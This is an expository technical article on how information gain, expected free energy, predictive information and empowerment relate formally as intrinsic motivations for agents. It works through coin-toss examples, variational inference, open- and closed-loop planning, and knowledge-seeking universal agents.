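# How expected free energy, empowerment, predictive information and information gain are formally related

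## Agents without external reward, and the quantities that describe them

An intrinsic motivation is an objective that an agent computes from its own beliefs and its interaction with the world, without external reward. Most learning agents do receive external reward. In reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward function (such as points in a game or distance walked), and the agent learns to maximize the expected sum of rewards. This works well if the designer has a useful reward function to specify, but there may be none for a new robot in an unknown environment with no task chosen yet. Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) pose the remaining question in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*: "Under minimal assumptions, how should an agent act?"

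The term "intrinsic motivation" comes from psychology, where it means doing an activity for its own satisfactions rather than for a separate result. For artificial agents, *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) allows an intrinsic reward to use what the agent observes during its lifetime, but not hidden properties of the environment. Many objectives meet this condition, including four that are closely related formally. Informally, these four make an agent do the following.

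- Information gain: choose actions whose results should change the agent's beliefs about the world the most.
- Expected free energy: choose actions that should bring about preferred observations and also reveal something about what causes them.
- Predictive information: choose actions that make the stream of observations varied, while its later part stays predictable from its earlier part.
- Empowerment: seek situations in which the available actions could make the largest perceptible difference to later observations.

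Information gain, the oldest of these quantities, comes from statistics. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used Shannon's theory of communication to measure how much information an experiment provides about an unknown parameter, given the experimenter's prior beliefs. He applied the measure to the design of experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than reach a decision. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, report wide use of "Lindley's measure" in developing prior distributions and optimal designs. If an agent takes the experimenter's place, every action becomes an experiment. Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, built such an agent, an ordinary reinforcement learner whose only reward was the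 change that each new observation made to its estimates of how the environment behaves.

The idea of empowerment came from dissatisfaction with utility functions, which somebody has to design and adjust for each new case. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for what the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's social status and the money in a person's bank account have in common, and found that each gives the organism more options. Predictive information was already used to measure complexity in time series when Ay and colleagues adopted it as an objective for robots in 2008 (cited by Biehl and colleagues). Expected free energy belongs to active inference, which treats both perception and action as minimising free energy quantities. *Active inference and epistemic value* (2015), by Friston, Rigoli and colleagues, starts from the premise that agents minimise the expected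 free energy of future outcomes. It splits this quantity into an extrinsic part, which reflects the agent's preferences, and an epistemic part, which reflects information.

These lines of work developed largely separately. As late as 2018, Biehl and colleagues knew of no unified or comparative treatment. Papers on active inference had also described expected free energy as having the same form as the free energy that governs perception, or even as following from it, which suggested that no other objective would fit the theory. Biehl and colleagues divided active inference into inference, approximation, action selection and objective, and concluded that the objective can be replaced. Their argument, like any comparison of the four objectives, depends on a common description of agent and environment.

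### The perception-action loop

The agent and its environment interact in discrete time steps. The environment's initial state produces a first observation, which enters the agent's memory. The agent then chooses an action based only on its memory. The next state depends on that action, the current state and possibly chance. The new state produces a new observation, the agent adds this observation and its action to memory, and the cycle repeats until a final time step.

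Biehl and colleagues write this perception-action loop as a Bayesian network, a diagram of arrows in which each variable depends directly only on the variables that point to it. The probability of an entire history is then a product of small factors. With e for the true state of the environment, m for memory, o for an observation and a for an action, one time step contributes

p(mₜ | oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, mₜ₋₁) · p(aₜ | mₜ) · p(eₜ | aₜ, eₜ₋₁) · p(oₜ | eₜ)

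The first two factors describe the agent and the last two describe the environment. A robot's action is the command it sends to a motor, since this is all it can know for certain. What the motor then does, including any noise, is part of the environment, as are the sensors and their noise.

Biehl and colleagues assume that the agent has a perfect memory, which keeps every past observation and action. Keeping the actions matters if the agent chooses with some randomness, because its earlier memory then doesn't determine what it did. The storage required grows only in proportion to time, but the computation is more demanding, as explained below.

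Klyubin and colleagues use a similar diagram, in which the action depends on the current sensor state. They also define what an agent does solely by what it perceives, a restriction that is relevant to this whole family of objectives. Influence that does not return through the agent's sensors is therefore not counted. For example, a neurosurgeon may notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but a patient who never perceives any result of this, directly or indirectly, will never know about it.

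### The generative model

The factors written with p describe the world as it is. In general the agent has no access to them. It has a generative model, an internal probability model, written with q, of how actions, hidden states and parameters produce observations. The notation from here on is O for observations, X for hidden states, Θ for unknown parameters and A for actions, with small letters for particular values. If o, x and a without an index stand for whole sequences, the model is

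q(o, x, θ | a) = q(θ) · q(x₀ | θ) · q(o₀ | x₀, θ) · ∏ₜ q(xₜ | aₜ, xₜ₋₁, θ) · q(oₜ | xₜ, θ)

The model samples the parameters once, then samples an initial state and its observation. At each step after that, the action and the previous state produce a new state, which produces an observation.

*Scene Construction, Visual Foraging, and Active Inference* explains that states are called "hidden" because an agent can infer them only indirectly, through observations that may be limited. Parameters are also unobserved, but they differ from hidden states in how they behave over time. Suppose a box holds two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides. Somebody draws a coin, and the agent tosses it repeatedly, reading each result through a smudged camera. The toss is the action A, and the camera's reading is the observation O. The face the coin shows is a hidden state X, which can change with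 every toss. The parameter Θ is which coin was drawn. It stays fixed, so evidence about it can accumulate across tosses. *Deep Active Inference and Scene Construction* applies the same distinction to the brain, assigning beliefs about states to neural activity and the model's parameters to slower-changing features such as synaptic strengths and network architecture. The term "information gain" is therefore incomplete until one specifies whether the information is about states or parameters.

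The agent feeds real observations and actions into its model, so the model's O and A must range over the same values as the real ones. Its hidden states need not resemble the true states of the environment. They can even be the full record of past observations and actions. Biehl and colleagues show that the model and its updates then become those of universal reinforcement learning, a theory of agents in unknown environments. No variable in the model influences the actions, since the agent does not model its own decision process. It sets past actions to what it did and future actions to the ones it is considering.

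Formulas that use p, the true dynamics of the system, look much like those that use q, the agent's model. Klyubin and colleagues originally defined empowerment on p, so it describes the agent's actual body and surroundings. Biehl and colleagues compute their objectives from q. If the model is wrong, the two calculations can give different values, and the agent can act only on the one computed from its model.

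Differences in notation can also cause confusion. Klyubin and colleagues and Biehl and colleagues use S for the sensor, but Storck and colleagues use it for the state of the environment. Papers on active inference usually write s for hidden states and o for observations.

### Uncertainty in bits

To measure information, we assume that the camera's reading always matches the face of the coin. We then no longer need the hidden state, only O and Θ. The agent starts by giving each coin a probability of ½, so its probability of heads on the first toss is ½ · ½ + ½ · 1 = ¾.

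The surprise of an outcome is the negative logarithm of its probability. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and here heads has a surprise of 0.415 bits and tails a surprise of 2 bits. Entropy is expected surprise, as Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, put it for the states of physical systems. For the toss this gives

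H(O) = ¾ · 0.415 + ¼ · 2 = 0.811 bits

A flip of a coin known to be fair has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. In an example from Belikov, a choice among ten equally likely outcomes has an entropy of about 3.32 bits. Much of the literature uses natural logarithms, which give values in nats; multiplying these by 1.44 converts them to bits.

Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty about one variable that remains once another is known. If the agent knew which coin it had, the toss would have an entropy of 1 bit for the fair coin and 0 for the two-headed one, so H(O|Θ) = 0.5 bits. The difference between the two entropies is the mutual information:

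I(O;Θ) = H(O) − H(O|Θ) = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits

Of the 0.811 bits of uncertainty about the toss, 0.311 come from not knowing which coin is being tossed and 0.5 from the randomness of the toss itself. The split matters for an agent that explores, because experience can reduce only the first part. An agent that sought uncertain outcomes for their own sake would keep tossing a fair coin forever, even with nothing left to learn about it.

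Mutual information is symmetric. The agent starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the type of coin and has 0.689 bits left on average after one toss, which is again a difference of 0.311 bits. Klyubin and colleagues point out that, because of this symmetry, mutual information does not identify causes. In this example, the influence runs only from the type of coin to the toss, yet the mutual information is the same in both directions.

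The remaining quantity, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same variable:

KL[P ‖ Q] = Σ P log₂(P/Q)

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if P and Q are equal. It can measure how far an observation moves a belief. Bayes' rule updates the belief by multiplying the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observation, then rescaling the products so that they sum to one. If the toss comes up tails, the coin must be the fair one, and the divergence of the new belief from the old is 1 bit. If it comes up heads, the probability of the two-headed coin rises from ½ to ⅔, and the divergence is only 0.082 bits. The average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is ¼ · 1 + ¾ · 0.082 = 0.311 bits, which is again the mutual information. In general, I(O;Θ) is the expected KL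 divergence of the posterior (the belief after the observation) from the prior.

The order of P and Q matters. Swapping them in the case of tails makes the divergence infinite, because the old belief gave probability ½ to a coin that the new belief rules out.

### Exact and approximate beliefs

An agent in the full loop makes the same kind of inference as the coin-tosser, but with more variables. It applies Bayes' rule to its generative model and its past observations and actions to get a posterior over past hidden states and parameters. Given a sequence of future actions the agent is considering, the model also yields predictions. Biehl and colleagues call the posterior and these predictions together a complete posterior.

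The exact calculation soon becomes intractable. Biehl and colleagues show that it requires a sum over every possible sequence of hidden states, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with time. With ten hidden states and twenty time steps, the sum already has 10²⁰ terms.

Variational inference replaces the sum with a search through a family of easy-to-handle distributions r(x, θ) for the member closest to the true posterior. The usual family treats all variables as independent, so it cannot express links between beliefs about them. With the smudged camera, for example, believing that the coin is two-headed should go together with believing that every face so far was heads, but this family cannot represent that connection.

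Measuring closeness to the posterior directly would require knowing the posterior, which is the thing the agent cannot compute. Variational free energy gets around this. It is

F = E_r[log₂ r(x, θ) − log₂ q(o, x, θ | a)]

where E_r is the average under r, and o and a are now the past observations and actions. The formula contains only r and the generative model, both of which the agent has. A little algebra turns it into

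F = −log₂ q(o | a) + KL[r(x, θ) ‖ q(x, θ | o, a)]

The first term is the surprise of the past observations. It is constant for a given model and data, so an agent that lowers F by changing r lowers only the second term, the divergence of its approximate posterior from the true one. Because this divergence is never negative, F is an upper bound on surprise. In machine learning, the negative of F is called the evidence lower bound.

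The coin example shows how F reaches its lower bound, the surprise. Suppose the agent has seen heads but has not yet changed its belief, so r still gives each coin ½. The surprise of heads is 0.415 bits, the divergence of r from the true posterior is 0.085 bits, and F is their sum, 0.5 bits. When r moves to ⅔ for the two-headed coin, the divergence becomes zero and F falls to its minimum, 0.415 bits. Free energy then "becomes the *surprise*", as *Deep temporal models and active inference* puts it.

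*The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making* also writes F as complexity minus accuracy. Complexity is the divergence of r from the prior, and accuracy is the expected log probability of the observations under r. The unchanged belief has zero complexity and an accuracy of −0.5 bits. The updated belief has a complexity of 0.082 bits and an accuracy of −0.333 bits, so updating increases accuracy more than it increases complexity.

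All of this concerns observations the agent already has. *Deep temporal models and active inference* argues that because changing a belief does not change what the agent observes, the agent can reduce surprise only by acting, which it does by minimising expected free energy. Future observations have no values yet to insert into F, so the agent has to average over them, using predictions that depend on the course of action it is considering.

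## Turning beliefs into values for future actions

In Biehl and colleagues' construction, an agent uses its generative model to predict the consequences of each course of action, scores the predictions with an objective, and then uses the scores to choose an action. These three steps are separate, so a designer can replace one without changing the others. Active inference merges belief updating and action selection into a single minimisation, but the separate version is easier to follow, and all four objectives fit into it.

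### One complete posterior for each action sequence

At time t the agent's memory holds a record h of all its past observations and actions. The agent enters this record into its generative model, together with a sequence of future actions a that it is considering, up to some last step T. Bayes' rule then gives a probability distribution over everything that remains unknown, which is the complete posterior for that sequence:

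q(o, x₋, x₊, θ | a, h)

Here o stands for the future observations, x₋ and x₊ for the past and future hidden states, and θ for the parameters. The complete posterior covers all of these jointly, so it contains everything the agent can conclude from its experience about the consequences of the action sequence a. Each sequence has its own complete posterior, so with two possible actions and ten steps ahead there are 1,024 of them.

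The agent doesn't have to compute each one from scratch, because every complete posterior is a product of two factors:

q(o, x₋, x₊, θ | a, h) = q(o, x₊ | a, xₜ₋₁, θ) · q(x₋, θ | h)

The second is the posterior factor. It contains what the agent has learned about past states and parameters, and it changes with every new observation, but it doesn't depend on future actions. The first is the predictive factor, which contains the consequences of actions. It is simply a piece of the generative model:

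q(o, x₊ | a, xₜ₋₁, θ) = ∏ₖ q(xₖ | aₖ, xₖ₋₁, θ) · q(oₖ | xₖ, θ), with k running from t to T

The factorisation works because the model's future depends on the past only through the latest hidden state xₜ₋₁ and the parameters θ. The record h therefore affects only how much weight the agent gives to each combination of xₜ₋₁ and θ when it averages over them, not the predictive factor itself.

In the coin example from the previous section, the predictive factor gives heads a probability of ½ if the coin is fair and 1 if it is two-headed. After a toss that comes up heads, these two numbers stay the same and only the posterior factor changes. The probability that the coin is two-headed rises to ⅔, which raises the predicted probability of heads on the next toss from ¾ to ⅚.

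### The objective as a function of beliefs

Biehl and colleagues define an intrinsic motivation as a function M that takes the set of complete posteriors and one action sequence, and returns a real number. Higher values are better, so objectives that an agent minimises, such as expected free energy, enter with a minus sign. Most objectives need only the complete posterior for that action sequence, but M takes the whole set because empowerment compares the results of many actions that the agent could take after the sequence ends.

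Suppose the agent also has a second coin, which it knows to be fair. At each step it can toss either this coin or the drawn one, whose type it doesn't know. It has seen no tosses yet and looks two steps ahead. One possible M is the information gain about the drawn coin's type, I(O;Θ). Another is the entropy of the two future observations, H(O), which is higher when the observations are more varied, even if they reveal nothing about the drawn coin. Both use the same four complete posteriors.

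| Action sequence | I(O;Θ) in bits | H(O) in bits |
|---|---|---|
| drawn, drawn | 0.549 | 1.549 |
| drawn, known | 0.311 | 1.811 |
| known, drawn | 0.311 | 1.811 |
| known, known | 0 | 2 |

The two objectives rank the sequences in opposite orders. An agent that maximises information gain tosses the drawn coin twice, while one that maximises entropy never tosses it. The two agents have the same beliefs, so their behaviour differs only because of M.

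The definition is very permissive. *Geometry of Friston's active inference* (Biehl, 2018), a shorter account of the same construction, adds a reward signal as one more component of the observation. The expected sum of future rewards is then a function of complete posteriors like any other. An objective can therefore have the form of M without being intrinsic, and Biehl and colleagues call the form necessary but not sufficient.

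This form does exclude some objectives, because M depends on the record h only through the beliefs that h produces. Suppose one agent has tossed the drawn coin and seen heads and then tails, and another has seen tails and then heads. Both now know that the coin is fair and have the same beliefs about future tosses, so any objective computed from those beliefs gives both agents the same values. A rule such as "avoid repeating your last action" fits only if the model represents that action in its beliefs. Biehl and colleagues justify the restriction with Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea that intrinsic motivation is about learning a better model of the world. They accept that an objective might reasonably depend on memory directly, and they leave open whether their form is general enough for a final definition.

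### Exact and variational values

Once M is in place, the agent's beliefs determine a value for every action sequence. If the beliefs are exact, the result is the Bayesian action-value function:

Q(a, h) = M(q(· | ·, h), a)

The dots indicate that M receives the complete posteriors for all sequences. To compute Q(a, h), the agent must first infer these posteriors exactly from its record and then apply M.

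Exact inference is rarely feasible, so the second version uses approximate beliefs. The agent replaces only the posterior factor, with a member r(x₋, θ | φ) of the simple family described earlier. The variational parameters φ are the numbers that pick out this member. Multiplying r by the exact predictive factor gives an approximate complete posterior for every action sequence, and M turns these into the variational action-value function:

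Q(a, φ) = M(r(· | ·, φ), a)

This function does no inference, so it returns a value for any φ, even one unrelated to the agent's experience. Q(a, φ\*) approximates Q(a, h) only after the agent has found the best parameters φ\* by minimising variational free energy. In the coin example, φ is the probability that r gives to the two-headed coin. If the agent has seen heads but still has φ = ½, it values the next toss of the drawn coin at 0.311 bits. After the agent updates to φ = ⅔, the value is 0.317 bits, which is exact because this small family contains the true posterior.

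Approximation errors matter more in larger problems. Biehl and colleagues warn that variational approximations tend to become overconfident and to neglect unlikely possibilities, which can make an information-seeking agent underestimate how much it could learn. If r wrongly gave the two-headed coin a probability of 0.99, the next toss would appear to offer only 0.035 bits of information, and the agent could lose interest in a coin it still knows little about.

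The 2015 version of active inference by Friston and colleagues leaves the predictive factor exact, as above, so the agent needs just one approximate posterior at each time step. A 2016 version also approximates the future. It gives the agent a separate approximate posterior for each action sequence and treats the hidden states at different times as independent of one another. Biehl's shorter account also has separate variational parameters for each sequence. In either case, the different versions of M require overlapping quantities, so an agent can reuse the same approximate beliefs if its designer changes the objective.

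### Choosing an action

The simplest rule is to find the sequence with the highest value and carry out its first action. The agent then observes the result, adds it to the record, and evaluates all sequences again, so it may never carry out the rest of the sequence it chose.

A softmax rule makes the choice random, with better sequences more probable:

p(a | h) = exp(γ · Q(a, h)) / Z

Z makes the probabilities sum to one, and γ, which is zero or positive, controls how strongly the values affect them. The agent gets the probability of each possible next action by adding up the probabilities of all sequences that begin with it. With information gain as the objective and the values in the table, the agent starts with either coin equally often when γ = 0, with the drawn coin 57% of the time when γ = 1, and with the drawn coin 92% of the time when γ = 10. As γ grows without limit, softmax becomes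 the maximum rule. For any finite γ, an action's probability depends on all the sequences that begin with it, whereas the maximum rule uses only the best one.

Reinforcement learning often uses softmax to add exploration. Biehl and colleagues suspect that this is unnecessary for many intrinsic motivations, which already drive exploration. They also mention another interpretation, in which precise choices take resources and a low γ represents an agent that saves resources by accepting somewhat worse actions. Active inference also relies on the softmax rule.

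Thompson sampling puts the randomness in the beliefs instead. The agent draws one pair (xₜ₋₁, θ) from its posterior factor. It then treats this pair as true, gives M only the predictive factor for that pair, and chooses the best sequence. Because it draws again each time, it tries hypotheses in proportion to how probable it currently believes them to be.

This rules out any objective that rewards learning about Θ, because an agent that acts as if it knew θ has no uncertainty about θ left to reduce. In the coin example, whether the agent draws "fair" or "two-headed", all four sequences have zero information gain, so it has no basis for choosing between them. Objectives that depend only on future observations and hidden states remain usable, because these can still be uncertain when θ is known. For instance, an agent that maximises the entropy of its observations will toss the known coin whenever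 it has drawn "two-headed", and will be indifferent when it has drawn "fair".

### Fixed sequences and adaptive policies

An agent that works this way responds to what it observes, because it re-evaluates at every step. But when it compares two action sequences, it assumes that it will carry each one out to the end, whatever it observes along the way. This is open-loop evaluation. In closed-loop planning, each action can depend on earlier actions and observations. *Memory Bounded Open-Loop Planning in Large POMDPs using Thompson Sampling* (2019) notes that open-loop planning generally gives suboptimal solutions when the environment involves chance.

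*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with ordinary rewards. An agent moves twice, up or down each time. If it goes down first, it receives 20 whatever it does next. If it goes up first, it lands in one of two places with equal probability. In one of them, moving up earns 30 and moving down earns nothing, and in the other the rewards are reversed. Both sequences that begin with "up" have an expected value of 15, so an open-loop planner goes down for 20. A closed-loop planner takes into account that it will see where it has landed. It goes up, picks the right second move, and receives 30 every time. Re-evaluating after the first step doesn't help the open-loop planner, because it has already gone down.

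Closed-loop methods assign values to belief states, meaning the agent's current beliefs b about whatever it cannot observe. A policy then maps belief states to actions, instead of listing the actions in advance. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents the same idea for unknown environments, where the belief state includes beliefs about how the environment works. Leaving out the discount on later rewards, the two kinds of value are

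closed-loop: V(b) = maxₐ [R(b, a) + E_o V(b′)]

open-loop: V(b) = maxₐ [R(b, a) + V(b̄)]

R(b, a) is the expected immediate reward. In the closed-loop formula, b′ is the agent's belief after observing o, and E_o averages over the possible observations. In the open-loop formula, b̄ is the agent's prediction of the next hidden state without using an observation. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, proves that the closed-loop value is never lower than the open-loop value when the objective is reward. Wei also bounds the benefit of anticipating the next observation by a multiple of the square root of that observation's expected information gain, so an observation that carries no information gives closed-loop planning no advantage.

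Closed-loop evaluation therefore gives a reward maximiser a reason to seek information. According to *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the optimal policy selects actions partly for what they reveal about the parameters, because the agent can use this knowledge to get more reward later. An agent following a fixed sequence of actions can't use what it learns to change what it does next, so information has no such indirect value. An open-loop agent will seek information only if M explicitly rewards it.

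Wei argues that an explicit reward for information partly makes up for the missing anticipation. He compares two agents that evaluate action sequences open-loop but update their beliefs as they go. One maximises reward alone, and the other maximises reward plus information gain, which is a common form of expected free energy. Wei derives a smaller upper limit on how far the second agent can fall short of the best closed-loop policy. This doesn't prove that the second agent does better, since an agent with a smaller upper limit can still have the larger shortfall. The proof also assumes that every action the agents encounter brings at least 2 nats (2.9 bits) of information. A coin toss can bring at most 1 bit, so the result doesn't apply to problems like the coin example.

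The comparison changes when information itself is the objective. Suppose the agent has one coin from each of two separate boxes. Each coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and the agent has two tosses in total to learn as much as it can about both. The best fixed sequence tosses each coin once and gains an expected 0.623 bits. An adaptive policy gains slightly more, an expected 0.627 bits, by tossing the first coin again if it lands heads and switching to the second if it lands tails. Tails shows that the first coin is fair, so there is nothing left to learn about it. The best policy can't do worse than the best fixed sequence, because a policy can ignore its observations and follow that sequence.

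This assumes that the agent evaluates each sequence as a whole. Much of the active inference literature instead sums separate values for each time step. Two tosses of the same coin then count as 0.311 + 0.311 = 0.623 bits, although together they can yield only 0.549, because the second toss partly repeats what the first has shown. With this sum, the open-loop value is higher than the closed-loop value, the reverse of Wei's inequality for rewards, and the agent values tossing one coin twice and tossing both coins once equally. Applying M to the full complete posterior avoids the double counting, because that distribution covers all future observations jointly.

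Active inference also has a closed-loop version. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) replaces the question "what would happen if I did that" with the question of what the agent would then believe about what would happen. The agent searches a tree of possible actions and outcomes, and updates its hypothetical beliefs at each branch. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, apply this recursion to problems in which an agent first pays for observations that leave the hidden state unchanged, then makes one final decision. With the sign reversed so that higher is better, the value of making observation k at a cost cₖ is

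V(observe k) = −cₖ + Iₖ(b) + E_o[maxₐ V(a, b′)]

Iₖ(b) is the expected information gain about the hidden state, and the value of a final decision is its expected reward. This formula adds information gain to the reward in the closed-loop formula above. The agent always takes the best action, which Cooper and Velasquez describe as the limit of softmax as γ goes to infinity.

They also claim that the formula removes the need to tune the weight of information against reward, because the derivation fixes this weight at 1 if both are in nats. But the costs and rewards in their formula come directly from the task. If a designer multiplies all of them by ten, information counts for a tenth as much as before. Wei makes the same point with a scaling factor λ on the reward, equivalent to giving information gain a weight of 1/λ. The derivation fixes the weight only after someone has decided how many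 nats a unit of reward is worth.

Closed-loop evaluation takes more computation than open-loop evaluation because there are far more policies than action sequences. With two actions, two possible observations and three steps, there are 8 action sequences but 128 ways to make each action depend on the earlier observations. Recursion avoids listing all of them, but the agent still has to update its beliefs at every branch. *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (2026) proposes a planner that compares the open-loop and closed-loop values at each belief state in the search. If they differ by no more than a set threshold, the planner uses the open-loop value and ignores the observation.

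### What the computation costs

Exact evaluation takes a lot of computation. The posterior factor requires the sum over hidden-state histories described earlier, and the number of histories grows exponentially with elapsed time. For n future steps, the predictive factor has k^n entries, where k is the product of the numbers of possible observations, hidden states and actions. With five observations, ten hidden states and two actions, k is 100, so the factor has a million entries for three steps and ten billion for five. The action-selection rules above also need a value for every action sequence, and the number of sequences is exponential in n.

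Variational inference removes the first of these sums, because the agent gets its approximate belief about the latest hidden state directly from φ\* without adding up histories. The integrals over θ also have exact formulas if the designer chooses conjugate priors, which keep the same mathematical form after an update. The sums over the future remain, because the predictive factor is still exact. Biehl and colleagues therefore expect that agents will have to be limited to looking a small, fixed number of steps ahead. Evaluating actions then takes the same amount of computation however long the agent has been running.

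Updating the beliefs takes more computation as time passes, even with the approximation, because an agent with perfect memory reprocesses its whole record at every step. With the usual algorithm, the work for each round of optimisation grows with the square of the elapsed time, and in experiments the number of rounds also appears to grow. Biehl and colleagues didn't know how fast that number grows. They suggested some form of forgetting so that the record the agent processes stops growing.

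## Information gain and knowledge-seeking agents

An agent that wants only to learn how its world works can use the information its observations should give about the parameters Θ as its action-value function:

Q(a, h) = I(O;Θ | a, h)

This objective made the agent in the earlier example toss the drawn coin twice. The same quantity appears in active inference as "novelty", one term of expected free energy.

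Mutual information compares the joint probability of observations and parameters with the product of their separate probabilities:

I(O;Θ | a, h) = Σ q(o, θ | a, h) · log₂ [q(o, θ | a, h) / (q(o | a, h) · q(θ | h))]

As before, the belief q(θ | h) doesn't depend on a. If we write the joint probability as q(o | a, h) · q(θ | o, a, h), the factor q(o | a, h) cancels inside the logarithm, leaving

I(O;Θ | a, h) = Σₒ q(o | a, h) · KL[q(Θ | o, a, h) ‖ q(Θ | h)]

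This is the expected KL divergence of the agent's future belief from its present one, as in the earlier coin example. We can also split the joint probability the other way, as q(θ | h) · q(o | θ, a, h), which gives

I(O;Θ | a, h) = Σ_θ q(θ | h) · KL[q(O | θ, a, h) ‖ q(O | a, h)]

In this form, an action is informative if the agent's hypotheses predict different results for it. The agent can calculate the information gain without working out its future beliefs.

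Both averages use the agent's own predictions. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016), which presents a method for exploration with neural networks, states the first identity with an average over the true dynamics instead. This is correct only if the agent's predictions already match the true dynamics. The expected change in belief from the first toss of the drawn coin is 0.541 bits if the coin is fair and 0.082 bits if it is two-headed. The agent doesn't know which coin it has, so it uses the average of the two, 0.311 bits.

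### Adding up information over time

For two observations, the total reduction in uncertainty about Θ is the reduction from the first plus the further reduction from the second. This is the chain rule for mutual information:

I(O₁,O₂;Θ | a) = I(O₁;Θ | a) + I(O₂;Θ | O₁, a)

Two tosses of the drawn coin therefore give an expected 0.549 bits, 0.311 from the first and 0.238 from the second. The 0.238 is an average over the first toss's outcomes, since a second toss gives an expected 0.317 bits after heads, which has probability ¾, and zero after tails.

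Information gain therefore works as an ordinary cumulative reward, provided the agent computes each step's reward from its belief at that step. Let b be the agent's joint belief about the latest hidden state and the parameters. The closed-loop formula from the previous section becomes

V(b) = maxₐ [I(O;Θ | a, b) + E_o V(b′)]

The reward for each step is never negative, and the agent can't increase its expected total by learning the same thing twice. If Θ is discrete, the expected total can't exceed H(Θ | h), the agent's initial uncertainty, because the uncertainty remaining at the end can't be negative. The agent can expect to gain at most 1 bit from the drawn coin, however often it tosses it. If H(Θ | h) is finite, the expected total is finite even over an infinite lifetime, so the agent doesn't need to discount later rewards.

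This limit disappears if Θ is continuous. If the coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, the agent expects to gain about 2.7 bits from 100 tosses and about 4.4 bits from 1,000. The expected gain grows without limit, but each further bit takes about four times as many tosses in total.

The divergences between successive beliefs add up in expectation, but they need not in a single run. Suppose the drawn coin lands heads and then tails. The two updates have divergences of 0.082 and 1.585 bits, which sum to 1.667, but the final belief diverges from the initial one by only 1 bit. If the agent's reward is instead the drop in entropy, the rewards add up in every run (here 0.082 + 0.918 = 1), but they can be negative. For example, if the agent starts with a probability of ⅔ that the coin is fair and sees heads, that probability falls to ½ and the entropy rises by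 0.082 bits. The two rewards have the same expected value, so an agent that maximizes expected reward makes the same choices with either.

### From single experiments to universal agents

Lindley's measure applied to a single experiment, and Storck and colleagues' learner received a reward after each change in its estimates. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, showed that an agent can explore an initially unknown world optimally in a broad class of environments. An optimal explorer has to plan ahead. If the agent must walk down a familiar corridor to reach a box of unknown coins, every step in the corridor has zero information gain, so an agent that considers only the next observation has no reason to enter it, but one that maximises V does.

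*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) applied this kind of objective to universal reinforcement learning, which studies agents that could face any computable environment. The standard agent is AIXI, which maximises expected reward. Its prior, based on Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, gives a weight of 2⁻ⁿ to an environment whose shortest description is n bits long. AIXI needs something to supply its rewards and can settle into suboptimal behaviour. Orseau's agent has no rewards and aims only to explore its world completely. He places it halfway between Solomonoff's theory, which covers only prediction, and AIXI.

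As mentioned earlier, Biehl and colleagues get the beliefs of such agents from their generative model by using the entire history as the hidden state. The next state is then the old history with one more action and observation attached. The agent already knows the history and the action, so it only has to predict the observation:

q(xₜ | aₜ, xₜ₋₁, θ) → q(oₜ | aₜ, h, θ)

The model no longer needs a separate part for how states produce observations, since each state already contains its observation. The initial state is just the first observation. What remains is a prediction and a belief update:

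q(o | a, h) = Σ_θ q(o | a, h, θ) · q(θ | h)

q(θ | o, a, h) = q(θ | h) · q(o | a, h, θ) / q(o | a, h)

Papers on universal agents use the same equations but write ν for θ, w for the weights q(θ | h) and ξ for the averaged prediction. Each value of θ is a complete hypothesis about the environment. Biehl and colleagues establish that the equations are the same for finite sets of observations and actions and a finite time. Their agents choose fixed action sequences, while universal agents usually choose policies.

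An agent with this model can represent environments that depend in any way on the distant past. Because the history keeps growing, the agent never encounters the same state twice, so everything it learns has to carry over to new situations through θ.

### Noise and the three versions of knowledge seeking

The three versions of the knowledge-seeking agent differ in how they score an observation. The Shannon version scores it by its surprise, −log₂ q(o | a, h), so the value of an action is the entropy of its observations. The square version uses −q(o | a, h), so the value is minus the sum of the squared probabilities. In the KL version, from *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013), the value is the information gain I(O;Θ | a, h).

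| What the agent believes about the coin | Shannon | Square | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly two-headed | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Two-headed or two-tailed, equally likely | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Two-headed or fair, equally likely | 0.811 | −0.625 | 0.311 |
| Certainly fair | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

All three versions prefer the coin that is either two-headed or two-tailed to the one that is certainly two-headed. In both cases every hypothesis predicts a definite result, so any uncertainty about the toss comes from not knowing which hypothesis is true. Rearranging the earlier formula for mutual information gives

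H(O | a, h) = I(O;Θ | a, h) + H(O | Θ, a, h)

If every environment the agent considers is deterministic, the last term is zero and the Shannon and KL versions coincide, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes.

The versions behave differently when the environment involves chance. The Shannon and square versions assign the same value to tossing a coin known to be fair as to tossing one that is either two-headed or two-tailed, so either agent could keep tossing the fair coin without learning anything. This is known as the noisy-television problem. In the MIRI interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau says that his 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments and otherwise "may stare at a detuned TV screen forever". An agent rewarded for its prediction error has the same weakness, because no agent can learn to predict static.

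The KL version ignores pure noise because it measures how much the hypotheses' predictions differ. If every remaining hypothesis gives heads a probability of ½, the average prediction is also ½, so the logarithm of their ratio is zero whichever way the coin lands. An agent that thinks the static might contain a pattern will still watch for a while, but it expects to learn less from watching as the evidence for randomness accumulates.

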